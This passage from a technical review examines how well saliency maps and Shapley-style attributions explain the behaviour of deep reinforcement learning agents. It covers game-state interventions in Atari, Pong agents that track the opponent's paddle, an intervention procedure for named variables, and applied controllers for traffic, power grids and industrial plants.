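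Methods other than masking can also benefit from a test that resembles them. Sarpong and Commey note that some researchers measure faithfulness by whether the credits add up to the change in output. Methods that guarantee this sum, such as exact integrated gradients, pass automatically. Sarpong and Commey also point out that a high score on one test of faithfulness doesn't imply a high score on another.

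### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Some recent work judges explanations using the agent's performance instead of a single output. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common procedure in which researchers remove the features an explanation marks as critical and measure how far performance falls. They can also remove the features marked as unimportant, which should make little difference.

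For the robot with only Left and Right, the procedure would favour a ranking that put the bearing first, because fixing the battery reading at 0 wouldn't change any action. But the procedure still relies on masked inputs, and over a whole episode the agent's mistakes can lead it into unfamiliar states where it makes more mistakes.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) introduces CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, which tests whether explanations capture how a particular model behaves in an open-world game. Its questions are designed so that general knowledge of such games isn't enough to answer them. This helps catch explanations that sound sensible but describe how a typical player would behave, which judging maps by eye can miss. A second part of the evaluation uses named variables from data on diabetes, credit and reoffending. There, an explanation counts as faithful if it predicts whether changing the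 input will raise or lower the model's predicted probability, so guessing would be right half the time. The models in this part are classifiers and have no Q-values.

These results provide little direct evidence about DQNs whose inputs are named variables such as speed or queue length. Binary Pac-Man comes closest among the agents tested here, but its inputs are grid squares. Beechey and Şimşek's Mastermind DQN does have named variables, but their accuracy figures measure how closely estimated credits match exact Shapley values, not whether those values identify what drives the agent. Huber expects the difference between explaining Q-values and explaining advantages to apply to inputs other than images, but his benchmark didn't test this.

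The insertion test would be easier to interpret for such agents because an analyst could score every possible ranking. Eight variables have 40,320 possible rankings but only 256 combinations of visible inputs. Running the network on each combination gives the insertion score of every ranking, so the analyst can see exactly how close a method comes to the best possible score for a given output and fill-in.

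## Interventions in the environment: does the credited variable drive the agent?

Weight-randomisation and insertion tests concern what a network outputs for a given input. To find out whether an agent's play depends on a variable, a researcher has to change the variable and let the agent act. This treats the attribution as a hypothesis to test. For example, if the score display gets much of the credit, an agent shown a false score should play differently.

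### Changing the game instead of the picture

Masking methods change a frame but not the underlying game state, so a ball that a researcher has painted over keeps moving and can still make the agent lose a point. If the researcher edits the state instead, the game renders the new frame by its own rules, and later frames follow from the edit.

Atrey and colleagues sort edits by what they change.

| Kind of edit | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
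|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | changed | same | same | adding noise to the frame |
| Semantics-preserving | changed | changed | same | mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | changed | changed | changed | moving the player elsewhere |

In research on causality, a "fat-hand" edit is one that changes more than the experimenter intended. Most saliency maps rely on distortions. Testing a claim about a concept, such as a gap in a wall of bricks, requires an edit that moves the gap while keeping it a gap.

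Such edits require a game that researchers can alter. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose state can be edited. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) overwrites the working memory of the original games. Its collection, HackAtari, has more than 224 variations. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds the game logic from scratch so that researchers can edit it directly.

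An edit can still fail to do what the experimenter wants. *Toybox* (2019) gives an example from Amidar, a game in which the player covers a grid of tracks while avoiding enemies. If the enemies follow a fixed timetable of positions, an enemy the experimenter moves will jump back to its scheduled position on the next step, so the experimenter also has to change the enemy's movement rule.

### One decision or a whole episode

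Suppose the robot from the earlier examples stands three steps to the left of its goal. Each step has a reward of −1, and arriving adds 10. With correct readings, the robot goes right three times and its undiscounted return is 7. If the bearing reading has the wrong sign for the first step only, the robot goes left once, turns round and arrives after five steps, for a return of 5. If the sign stays wrong, the robot walks away from the goal until it reaches the step limit, and with a limit of 50 its return is −50.

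A false reading changes the Q-values at the first step by the same amount whether it is brief or lasting, and an attribution describes only that step. Over an episode, the agent faces the results of its own mistakes, and its later actions may correct an error or compound it. The local outcome credits of Beechey and colleagues measure the return, but they hide information in only one state, so they are closer to a test of a brief error than of a lasting one.

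The agent's actions can also change the variable under study. In Amidar, an agent that starts to play badly sees a lower score, which may affect its next moves. An experimenter can remove this feedback by setting the displayed score independently of play.

### Claims that nobody tested

Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour, with 46 such claims in total.

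| Type of map | Claims | Claims that explain behaviour | Claims with further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object masking | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention units in the network | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

In all 46 claims, researchers took the highlighted area to be what the agent was focusing on. Only three claims had further evidence, and it was limited. For one, the researchers produced saliency maps from more runs. For the other two, they altered the image, for instance by adding an object. They did not change the game's state for any of the three.

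Some claims couldn't have been tested. One was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, with no account of what the agent would do differently if it had understood. Atrey and colleagues recommend that such claims always state which objects are salient, what representation the agent has therefore learned, and what behaviour results, so that an experimenter can check each part.

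Researchers still treat saliency maps as proof of what drives an agent. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, suggests that a trained Atari agent may rely on spurious visual features, and cites saliency maps as the empirical verification.

### Three hypotheses about Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues then tested three hypotheses of their own, using gradient, blur and object-masking maps. Their agents were A2C agents, not DQNs.

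In Breakout, a player can knock a tunnel through the bricks and bounce the ball along the top of the wall. Maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested the first hypothesis, that the agent had learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and aim at it. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the whole brick pattern sideways. If the hypothesis were right, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead it became fainter when the bricks moved left and stronger when they moved right. Also moving the ball and paddle to the far left did not restore the original highlighting, and neither did mirroring the scene.

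The highlight therefore depended on the tunnel's location, and the map is poor evidence that the agent aims at tunnels in general. The agent could still do so, because the experiment measured saliency around the moved tunnels and not where the agent sent the ball.

The second hypothesis was that the Amidar agent used the displayed score as a guide to its route. The score was often as bright on the maps as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues falsified the display in four ways:

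- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and lowered it by 1 to 20 at every step.

Atrey and colleagues averaged 50 samples for each edit over the first 1,000 steps. The edits all hurt play, some more than others, usually because the agent died early. Yet the saliency of the score display stayed very close to its level in the unaltered games. The correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, and only one of the four was significant. After an early death, the researchers held the reward constant and set the saliency to zero, which would tend to raise these correlations if it had any effect.

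The map was right to highlight the score, because false scores changed how the agent played. But it didn't show how large the effect was, since similar brightness went with both mild and severe damage to play, or how the agent used the score. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent could use the score as a clock to look up memorised moves. Erratic scores would disrupt such an agent, but they would also disrupt one that reacts badly to any unfamiliar number.

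The third hypothesis was that the agent identifies nearby enemies and avoids them, since enemies seemed brighter when they were close. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer to the player or farther away. A negative correlation between distance and saliency would support the hypothesis.

| Enemy | Correlation in recorded play | p-value | Correlation after moving the enemy | p-value |
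|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | 0.26 | −0.001 | 0.97 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.35 | 0.039 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.119 | 0.0002 | −0.022 | 0.79 |
| 4 | −0.275 | below 0.0001 | −0.028 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.13 | −0.063 | 0.47 |

The correlation of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames would have a p-value far below 0.35.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency and distance are uncorrelated, which is too strong for enemy 4. Its saliency was somewhat higher when it was close to the player, as the hypothesis predicts. But the pattern disappeared when the researchers set the distance themselves, so something else must have produced it, perhaps the part of the board where this enemy usually meets the player. Someone with only the recordings could have taken the pattern as support for the hypothesis. As in Breakout, the experiment measured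 saliency, not behaviour, so the agent may well avoid nearby enemies anyway.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring rather than explaining. Their results support using maps this way, but three case studies on two games can't establish how often maps are misleading.

### What carries over to DQNs

Atrey and colleagues call their choice of A2C arbitrary because they were testing a way of reasoning, not a type of agent. Their agents used the convolutional network that Mnih and colleagues designed for the DQN. A DQN's frames come from the same games, so masking them also leaves the game state unchanged, and a highlight can likewise depend on location. The survey also covers maps that Wang and colleagues and Iyer and colleagues developed for networks that output Q-values.

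The specific findings are less likely to apply to DQNs. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Beylier, Selder and colleagues, compares agents with identical network architectures in Breakout. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60 percent of the credit in DQN agents and a variant called QR-DQN, but about 20 percent in A2C and PPO agents. Moving the tunnel could therefore have a different effect on a DQN's map.

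Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) documented a further problem, specific to interventions on a DQN's game, in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a DQN with the double and dueling refinements on an editable copy of Amidar, then made one type of change before each game: removing one to four enemies, shifting one enemy along its path, adding a stretch of track, marking one to four stretches as already covered, or moving the player's starting point.

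In one example, marking a single stretch as covered cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, although it left the agent closer to finishing the level. After changes to covered stretches or the starting point, the agent mostly stood still. Its network consistently overestimated the value of the altered states, whereas its errors in normal play were small and centred on zero. Rewards were lowest in the conditions with the largest overestimates.

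The agent seems to have failed because the whole state was unfamiliar, rather than because its decisions normally depend on that one stretch of track, which is always uncovered at the start of a normal game. Witty and colleagues found that the activations in the network's last layer were furthest from those in training in the states where the agent did worst. A drop in return after an edit could therefore mean either that the agent relies on the edited variable or that the edited state is unfamiliar, even when the game has drawn every frame by its own rules.

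As a check, Witty and colleagues trained separate agents in each altered game. In four of the five conditions, these agents earned 74 to 94 percent of the normal reward, so those four games were playable. With enemies removed, they earned only 14 percent, so a low reward in that condition is weak evidence against the original agent.

### Pong agents that follow the opponent's paddle

In Atari Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down after a short delay. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a correlation of 99.6 percent between the heights of that paddle and the ball over 100,000 frames of random play. An agent can therefore infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

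Attribution maps for PPO and DQN agents playing Pong highlighted the agent's own paddle, the ball and the opponent's paddle, which all seem relevant to the game. When Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, the PPO agents' performance fell to the level of random play, and the DQN agents' performance dropped similarly.

Others had suspected this weakness. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) reports that agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball scored better but seemed to use the opponent's paddle as an extra sign of where the ball was. *Does DQN really learn?* (2022) notes that a small change in the opponent's policy can confuse a DQN, and varies the opponent during training to prevent this.

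Blüml and colleagues tested more agents in a version of Pong where the opponent stands still whenever the ball moves towards the agent. Everything stays visible, and returning the ball is no harder than before. Scores are the agent's points minus the opponent's, in games played to 21.

| Agent | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 (DQN variant) | 5 | −13 |
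| i-DQN (DQN variant) | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN (DQN variant) | 20 | −16 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

All four value-based agents went from winning to losing heavily, even though the ball was still visible. IMPALA, an actor-critic agent with a different network, performed almost as before.

The maps of Delfosse and colleagues correctly highlighted the opponent, which mattered a great deal. They also highlighted the ball, but it would be wrong to infer from this that the agents could play by watching the ball. A map with three highlighted objects is compatible with an agent that follows the ball, one that follows the opponent, and one that needs the two to agree.

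The scores don't show which of these agents a DQN is, because a motionless opponent is also unfamiliar and the network could fail for that reason alone. Delfosse and colleagues have better evidence for agents they built to choose actions with a decision tree over named relations. The tree for Pong compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. When they removed the opponent from the inputs and retrained, the new agents could play both normal Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. For a DQN, a more direct test would be to shift the ball and the opponent separately in the game state and record which one the agent's paddle follows.

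Other maps of Pong have highlighted different objects. Greydanus and colleagues found that as the ball approached, their strong actor-critic agent attended to little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. After the agent hit a shot that the opponent couldn't return, the map centred on the ball, although neither paddle could then affect the outcome. They inferred that the agent had overfitted to its opponent. The later experiments make this plausible, but the map alone did not show that the opponent's paddle was the cue.

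### Are easier games a fair test?

An agent may score lower in an altered game simply because the game is harder, so Blüml and colleagues concentrate on simplified games. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games and then played one variation of it. Human scores rose in 13 of the variations, while most of the trained agents' scores fell sharply. Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts.

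This follows more clearly for Pong than for some of the other games. In a variation of Kangaroo without the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, DQN's score fell from 9,669 to 19. But punching monkeys earns points, and Delfosse and colleagues observed that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch them instead of climbing to the joey they are meant to rescue. Removing the monkeys takes away the agent's source of points as well as a danger, so the lower score doesn't establish that the agent used the monkeys as a cue for anything else.

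### Bricks that matter to some DQNs

In Breakout, Beylier and colleagues found a case where the credits matched the effect of an intervention. They changed the colour of the bricks and measured the relative change in score for ten agents per algorithm at regular points in training. The DQN and QR-DQN agents, which gave the bricks most of the credit, lost nearly all of their score at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents, which gave the bricks little credit, played about as well as before. As a control, they recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels but received little credit, and found no measurable effect on any of the algorithms.

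The design answers several of the earlier objections. The control makes it unlikely that just any colour change would have disrupted the agents, and the comparison between algorithms uses the same game. For DQN and QR-DQN, three other types of map also gave the bricks a large share of the credit. Still, recolouring tests whether an agent depends on how the bricks look, and neither result shows whether it uses their positions.

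The result also doesn't hold for every DQN and every colour. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red, their DQN scored 144 instead of 123, a difference well within the uncertainty, while i-DQN's score fell from 259 to 103. Breakout's wall already contains a red row, so red may be a familiar colour to the network. Turning the paddle and ball red reduced DQN's score to 4. A single change of colour is therefore a weak test of whether an agent depends on an object.

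### A procedure for named variables

These experiments are easier when the inputs are named variables, such as speed or battery level, because the experimenter can set each one directly. The following steps combine the controls used in the game studies.

1. Write down the claim before the experiment, with the states it covers and a result that would refute it. For the robot, the claim could be that replacing the battery reading changes the greedy action in at least 10 percent of states.
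2. Decide whether to change the reading or the world. A false battery reading tests whether the network uses the battery input. Draining the actual battery also changes what the robot can do, so its return could fall even if every action stayed the same.
3. Freeze the variable at an earlier value, or replace it with a value from another recorded state. Check that the new combination can occur, and replace variables that constrain each other, such as the angles of connected joints, as a group.
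4. Run the altered and unaltered versions from the same state with the same random seed. Record all the Q-values, the action gap and the greedy action after one step, and then let the episode continue and record the return.
5. Repeat the experiment with a variable that has about the same credit and with one that has almost none, using changes of similar size relative to each variable's normal range. If the uncredited variable does as much damage, the credits don't predict influence, or the edit itself is upsetting the agent.
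6. Train another agent in the altered environment, or test a simple controller there, to check that the task is still possible.

The robot example shows why both the Q-values and the actions need recording. Suppose b and d are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and the robot also has a clock, which its network ignores. The table gives the average effect of replacing each reading with one from a random state.

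| Replaced reading | Share of credit for Q(Right) | Mean change in Q(Right) | Greedy actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 80% | 2.67 | 0% |
| Bearing | 20% | 0.67 | 50% |
| Clock | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The battery gets four times as much credit as the bearing and has four times the effect on Q(Right), but the claim in step 1 is false. An experimenter who recorded only one of the two effects would either accept the ranking or reject it outright, depending on which one they recorded.

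### Redundant variables and rare states

The procedure can miss a variable that the agent uses if another variable can take its place. With the two interchangeable batteries, for example, the experimenter must freeze both readings at zero to see any effect. Testing every pair is practical when there are few variables (eight form 28 pairs), but larger groups soon become too numerous to test.

Step 3 makes this problem worse by requiring combinations that can occur. In Pong, an experimenter might replace the opponent's height with one recorded when the ball was at the same height. The new height would be almost identical to the old one, so the agent would play as before, and the test would miss its dependence on the opponent. Only a state with the opponent's paddle well above or below the ball can reveal the dependence, and the agent has never seen such a state. It makes sense to run the test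 with both kinds of state. If only the unfamiliar states change the agent's play, the training in step 6 helps show whether they are playable at all.

Recorded data can't replace intervening in the environment to separate variables that move together. *Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) describes an attempt to use the gradients of a network trained on recordings to identify which of an agent's observations respond to its actions. About half of the observations the method selected were distractors, which moved together with the responsive observations but didn't respond to the actions. The network predicted the next state, not Q-values, but a DQN's gradients are ambiguous in the same way when variables always move together.

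Researchers can sometimes change the training environment to remove the redundancy. Beylier and colleagues trained PPO agents to control a simulated arm that presses coloured buttons. The buttons never moved, so the agents could find them by sensing the arm's position, and the attributions credited that sense more than vision. When new agents were trained with button positions that shifted randomly by 10 centimetres, the attributions credited the buttons on the screen significantly more. This supports the idea that the first agents had relied on a redundant cue, but the new agents also scored far lower, and their attributions come from different networks.

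A test can also miss an effect that occurs only in rare states. Suppose a collision sensor changes the robot's action in one state out of a thousand. A random sample of 300 states has a 74 percent chance of containing none of them, and the sensor would then look as irrelevant as the clock. Even if the action changes in none of 300 independent states, the true share of states where it changes could be as high as about 1 percent. Some runs should therefore start where the claim predicts an effect, such as close to an obstacle, and be reported separately from the average over ordinary states.

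## Use in control problems, and what people learn from attributions

Controllers for traffic lights, power grids and factory equipment usually take named variables as inputs, so an engineer could test their attributions by changing those variables. Applied studies seldom include such tests and tend to rely on whether the attributions look right to someone who knows the system. Few of these studies apply attribution to a DQN.

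### Traffic signals, power grids and production

Schreiber, Ramos and Bazzan (2021), in *Towards Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, used deep Q-learning to train an agent that controls traffic signals. They applied SHAP to each of the agent's actions so that an engineer can see how each feature affects each action. They report that their approach improved travel time by 21 percent and waiting time by 28 percent. These gains are evidence of good control but little evidence that the attributions are accurate, since attributions can be accurate or misleading whether the controller is good or bad.

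*SafeRL-Lite* (2025), a software library for training agents under safety constraints, uses KernelSHAP to divide the Q-value of a fixed action among the input features. It therefore also credits features that raise or lower all the Q-values together, such as the robot's battery level. The library can also block an unsafe action and make the agent take another, which attributions of the Q-values would not reveal. For example, if the goal is on the left but a rule stops the robot from turning left beside a ledge, the robot goes right even though Left has the higher Q-value. An analyst should therefore record every step at which a safety rule changed the action.

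Other traffic studies explain agents that output a policy. *Reinforcement learning with explainability for traffic signal control* applies SHAP to an agent that controls the signals at a roundabout with 11 signal phases. The agent is trained by policy gradient, so it learns action probabilities directly. The paper concludes that SHAP can extract meaningful explanations from the road detectors' readings. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) train an agent with PPO and explain it by its attention weights, which control how strongly the network combines information about different lanes and phases. They report that the weights match established principles of traffic engineering, and they offer this as a reason to trust the controller.

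*Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies explanation methods to agents that handle power-grid emergencies. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an agent that takes corrective action in a 36-bus system (a bus is a junction in the grid) and concluded that their feature-importance method makes the agent more transparent and reliable. The reliability claim is harder to support because attribution doesn't change the agent. It can improve reliability only if someone uses it to fix a fault or to decide when to overrule the agent.

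In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) applied DeepSHAP and gradient times input to a production-scheduling agent. They criticize explanation methods for lacking falsifiability, a problem Atrey and colleagues also found when they reviewed claims based on saliency maps.

### A robot lever

In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) explain the actions of a robot arm that moves a lever to a target angle. They trained it with DDPG, an actor-critic method. The attributions divide each of the agent's four action outputs among its eight inputs. The outputs move the shoulder, elbow and wrist and open or close the gripper. The inputs are three joint angles, the gripper opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the hand to the lever, and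 the lever's current and target angles. Remman and colleagues recorded 15 episodes on the real robot, explained three moments from two of them, and drew the fill-in values from the other 13.

The joint angles determine where the hand is, so they carry much of the same information as the distances. This makes the fill-in rule important. Remman and colleagues compared KernelSHAP, which uses marginal fill-in, with causal SHAP, which fills in the hidden variables as they would be if someone had set the visible ones:

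v(C) = E[f(X) given do(X_C = x_C)]

The symbol "do" marks an intervention. The analyst has listed the joint angles only as causes of the hand's distance from the lever, so setting an angle moves the hand and changes the distance, but setting the distance does not change the angles.

To see how this moves credit in a simplified case, suppose one joint angle j and one distance d are always equal, both have a mean of 0, and both equal 1 in the current state. The table gives their credits for two possible networks.

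| Network output | Marginal fill-in | Conditional fill-in | Causal fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4d | 0 and 4 | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| 4j | 4 and 0 | 2 and 2 | 4 and 0 |

In the first row, causal fill-in gives half the credit to a joint angle that the network does not use. This makes sense for predicting the effect of moving the joint, because the distance then changes too, but it is misleading for predicting the effect of a failure in the joint's sensor.

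The results on the robot followed this pattern, with KernelSHAP generally giving more credit to the distances and causal SHAP giving more to the joint angles. At the moment the arm was pulling the lever, the two distances received over half of the total KernelSHAP credit for three of the four outputs.

Remman and colleagues conclude that causal SHAP can agree better with human intuition, partly because controlling joints requires knowing their positions. But they had placed the joint angles above the distances in the causal order, and they say this is why the joints gained credit, so the method's agreement with intuition partly reflects an assumption they had built in. Causal SHAP went against intuition at the moment of grasping, when it gave the lever's current angle the least credit overall. They call this curious, since grasping the lever requires knowing where it is. They did not disturb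 any readings or move any joints to test which method's credits better predicted the robot's response.

### A cooling plant and a compressed-air system

Stobert, Lademann and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Strategy Optimization*, studied a PPO agent that controls a simulation of a real cooling plant in the metal processing industry. The agent's 36 inputs are 18 temperatures, 15 operating states and tank levels, the outdoor temperature, the humidity and the electricity price. Of its 13 output commands, 11 switch equipment on or off and two set valves. KernelSHAP drew its fill-in values from a random sample of one simulated year.

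One study explained a plant controller's decisions over a single hot September day in two-minute steps, then aggregated the nearly 337,000 credits from all 720 steps. The plant's internal temperatures dominated, while weather and electricity price had little influence.

The finding may not hold on other days. If prices that day stayed close to their yearly average, the price would get little credit even if the agent reacts strongly to a price spike. Because the weather also affects the water temperatures, an agent could respond to a heatwave by reading those temperatures alone, and marginal fill-in would then give the outdoor temperature no credit. A useful test would be to rerun the day with another day's prices and count how many commands change.

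Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a test in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*. They compared two actor-critic methods, SAC and PPO, on an industrial compressed-air system. Alongside SHAP, they fed the agent hand-built states, such as different tank pressures combined with rising demand forecasts, and looked at how its output changed. Tank pressure and forecasts had more influence than information about the individual compressors.

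Hand-built states show whether the output depends on a variable and changes in a sensible direction. But they are static and often lie outside the training data, so they don't show how the pressure would develop over an hour of altered decisions. Bezold and colleagues also ranked the inputs by mean absolute slope, so normalising the demand forecasts differently could have changed their rank.

| | Robot lever | Cooling plant | Compressed air |
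|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | DDPG | PPO | SAC and PPO compared |
| Inputs | 8: joints, gripper, distances, lever angles | 36: temperatures, operating states, weather, price | Pressure, demand forecasts, compressor data |
| Target | 4 movement commands | 13 switch and valve commands | Compressor control |
| Most credit | Distances or joint angles, depending on the fill-in rule | Internal temperatures | Pressure and forecasts |
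| Check on the credits | Human intuition | Recorded behaviour | Hand-built input states |

All three studies attribute the agent's commands to input features, so they avoid the problem of credit that is common to every action's Q-value. Because they don't attribute Q-values, they also don't show how well doing so would have worked.

### Agreement with experts

An expert can catch some faults by checking the attributions. If high tank pressure were credited for the agent's decision to run the compressors harder, an engineer would notice that something was wrong with either the agent or the attribution. An expert's approval is much weaker evidence that both are sound, because an unfaithful attribution can also look sensible.

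Suppose, for illustration, that half of all attributions are faithful, and that an expert would approve 80 percent of the faithful ones and 60 percent of the others. The probability that an approved attribution is faithful is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57 percent, only slightly above the original 50 percent. The 60 percent is invented, but a high figure wouldn't be surprising. Any competent compressor controller relies on pressure, so a method that credited whatever engineers watch would get their approval every time. Beechey and colleagues' account of the taxi's coordinates also seemed reasonable until they discovered that they had swapped the two credits.

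Disagreement between an attribution and an expert is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have learned something the expert doesn't know. Stobert and colleagues' agent saved energy by running the cooling circuits warmer than the conventional controller did. It also used one of two identical chillers more often than the other. Engineering principles give no reason to prefer either one, so an expert can't use plausibility to judge an attribution for that preference.

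Agreement between an expert's expectations and the attributions would be stronger evidence if the expert wrote down a prediction before seeing the attributions, and if that prediction could easily have been wrong. For example, the expert could predict that the second chiller's switch will depend on the return temperature but not on the price, which is riskier than predicting only that temperature will matter. An engineer could then test the prediction in the simulator.

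### Looking beyond one step

Gozlan and Goldman (2026), in *SPOTting the Future*, raise a different objection to SHAP in traffic control, which is that its credits concern a single time step and don't show how a decision affects later traffic. A Q-value accounts for later traffic but combines all of it into one number, and dividing that number among the inputs doesn't show which queue will grow.

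The SPOT method builds a tree of possible futures for a human operator who must decide whether to follow the agent's advice. It samples actions from the agent's policy, simulates the state each one leads to, and repeats this from the new states up to a fixed depth. The operator can then compare the most often sampled path with one that starts with the second most common action. In the demonstration, the agent's observation has 21 numbers describing the traffic signal and eight incoming lanes, and the program translates these numbers into readable text.

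SPOT needs a simulator and, for a DQN, action probabilities. It gets these probabilities by applying softmax to the Q-values. In the state b = 1, d = 0.5, the greedy robot always turns right, but SPOT would draw Left in about 27 percent of its samples.

The method can put the wrong action first when two Q-values are close. With two actions and a gap of 0.04, the average in Seaquest, the lower-valued action would rank first in about 42 percent of trees built from 100 samples, if ties are broken at random. Gozlan and Goldman prove that the error approaches one half for two actions as the probabilities become equal. For a DQN, starting one path with the greedy action and another with the second-best action would be simpler, since the Q-values already identify both.

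### Dividing a Q-value by type of reward

Another way to explain a Q-value is to split it by the kinds of reward it predicts instead of by input. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward c, and adds them up to choose an action:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

A program can draw the components of each Q-value as bars. Suppose the robot's Q-value for Right is 14.5, made up of 16 for reaching the goal and −1.5 for energy, and its Q-value for Left is 13.5, made up of 15.5 and −2. The goal and energy then each account for half of the gap of 1. The bars show what the robot is predicted to gain by turning right, but not which inputs the prediction depends on.

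When a DQN is trained, all the components must use the same next action, the one with the highest total. Otherwise, the bars will show a return that the agent can't get. Suppose the next state offers two actions, one with components of 6 and 0 and the other with 0 and 5. The best available total is 6, but taking the highest value of each component separately gives 11.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars and saliency maps on 124 people who were not computer science students and had never taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game, choosing one of four objects to attack at each decision. It received six types of reward, such as those for damage to an enemy or friendly fort. It had learned with SARSA, which resembles Q-learning but updates each value from the action the agent takes next instead of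 the best one.

Four groups of participants saw maps, bars, both or neither. For each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice, then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent worked, and the researchers scored the descriptions. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported test statistics.

| Comparison of description scores | p-value | Variance explained |
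|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 | 12% |
| All who saw bars against all who did not | 0.012 | 5% |
| All who saw maps against all who did not | 0.086 | 2% |

The bars helped people notice an error in the agent's values. Its Q-values included large penalties for harming friendly units, even for actions that attacked enemies. SARSA had learned these penalties because the agent sometimes attacked friendly units at random while exploring. After training, it seemed to attack them only when it had no other option. Only eight people pointed out the error, and all of them had seen the bars. A DQN would be less prone to this error because its updates assume that the agent will take the best action next.

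The evidence that maps have a special benefit is weaker. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, and ten of them had seen maps. If half of the participants saw maps, chance alone would produce ten or more about 15 percent of the time.

Better descriptions did not come with more accurate predictions of the agent's choices. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved with practice. On three decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. When the agent's choice was counterintuitive, every group did worse than random guessing.

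One likely reason is the amount of material. With four actions and six reward types, each decision had 24 bars, and the program could draw five maps for each bar. The extra time people took when they saw both explanations was more than the extra times for bars alone and maps alone combined. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten times for the other three groups together.

### Maps and selected scenes for DQN agents

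Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested explanations of DQNs. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the ordinary rewards, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received the ordinary rewards plus a penalty for being caught by a ghost. They then showed short videos of each agent to 133 people recruited online.

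Each video showed five scenes from the agent's play, chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a method that looks for varied states with a large gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values. Half of the groups also saw saliency maps, made with a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, as green highlights on the game.

In one task, participants chose which of two agents should play for them and received a bonus for picking the better one. In another, they described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to it. The researchers scored these selections for all three agents together and deducted points for wrong objects. Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 5.

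| Scenes and maps | Correct choice of agent | Object score | Satisfaction after the strategy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no maps | 54% | 1.50 | 3.17 |
| Random, with maps | 65% | 0.73 | 3.12 |
| Selected, no maps | 70% | 2.50 | 3.63 |
| Selected, with maps | 71% | 2.55 | 3.52 |

Selecting the scenes had the clearest effect. Without maps, it raised the share of correct choices from 54 to 70 percent. The effect size was 0.30, meaning that if we picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw selected scenes would do better 30 percentage points more often than worse. For the object score, the effect size was 0.34 without maps and 0.58 with them.

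The maps brought no statistically significant improvement in either task. The rise from 54 to 65 percent had an effect size of 0.21 and a p-value of 0.062. People who saw maps with the selected scenes also wrote somewhat better descriptions of the strategies (effect size 0.195, p = 0.088), mainly because they more often mentioned that the agent attended to the area around Pac-Man. Two of the researchers who trained the agents wrote the answer key. They knew what each agent received rewards for, but they couldn't infer from the rewards alone which part of the screen the network used.

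With random scenes, the maps may have made people worse at selecting objects. Huber and colleagues appear to have tested only for an improvement, and got a p-value of 0.965. A test for harm would give about 0.035. Because they had not predicted any harm, this is a reason to repeat the experiment rather than a firm result.

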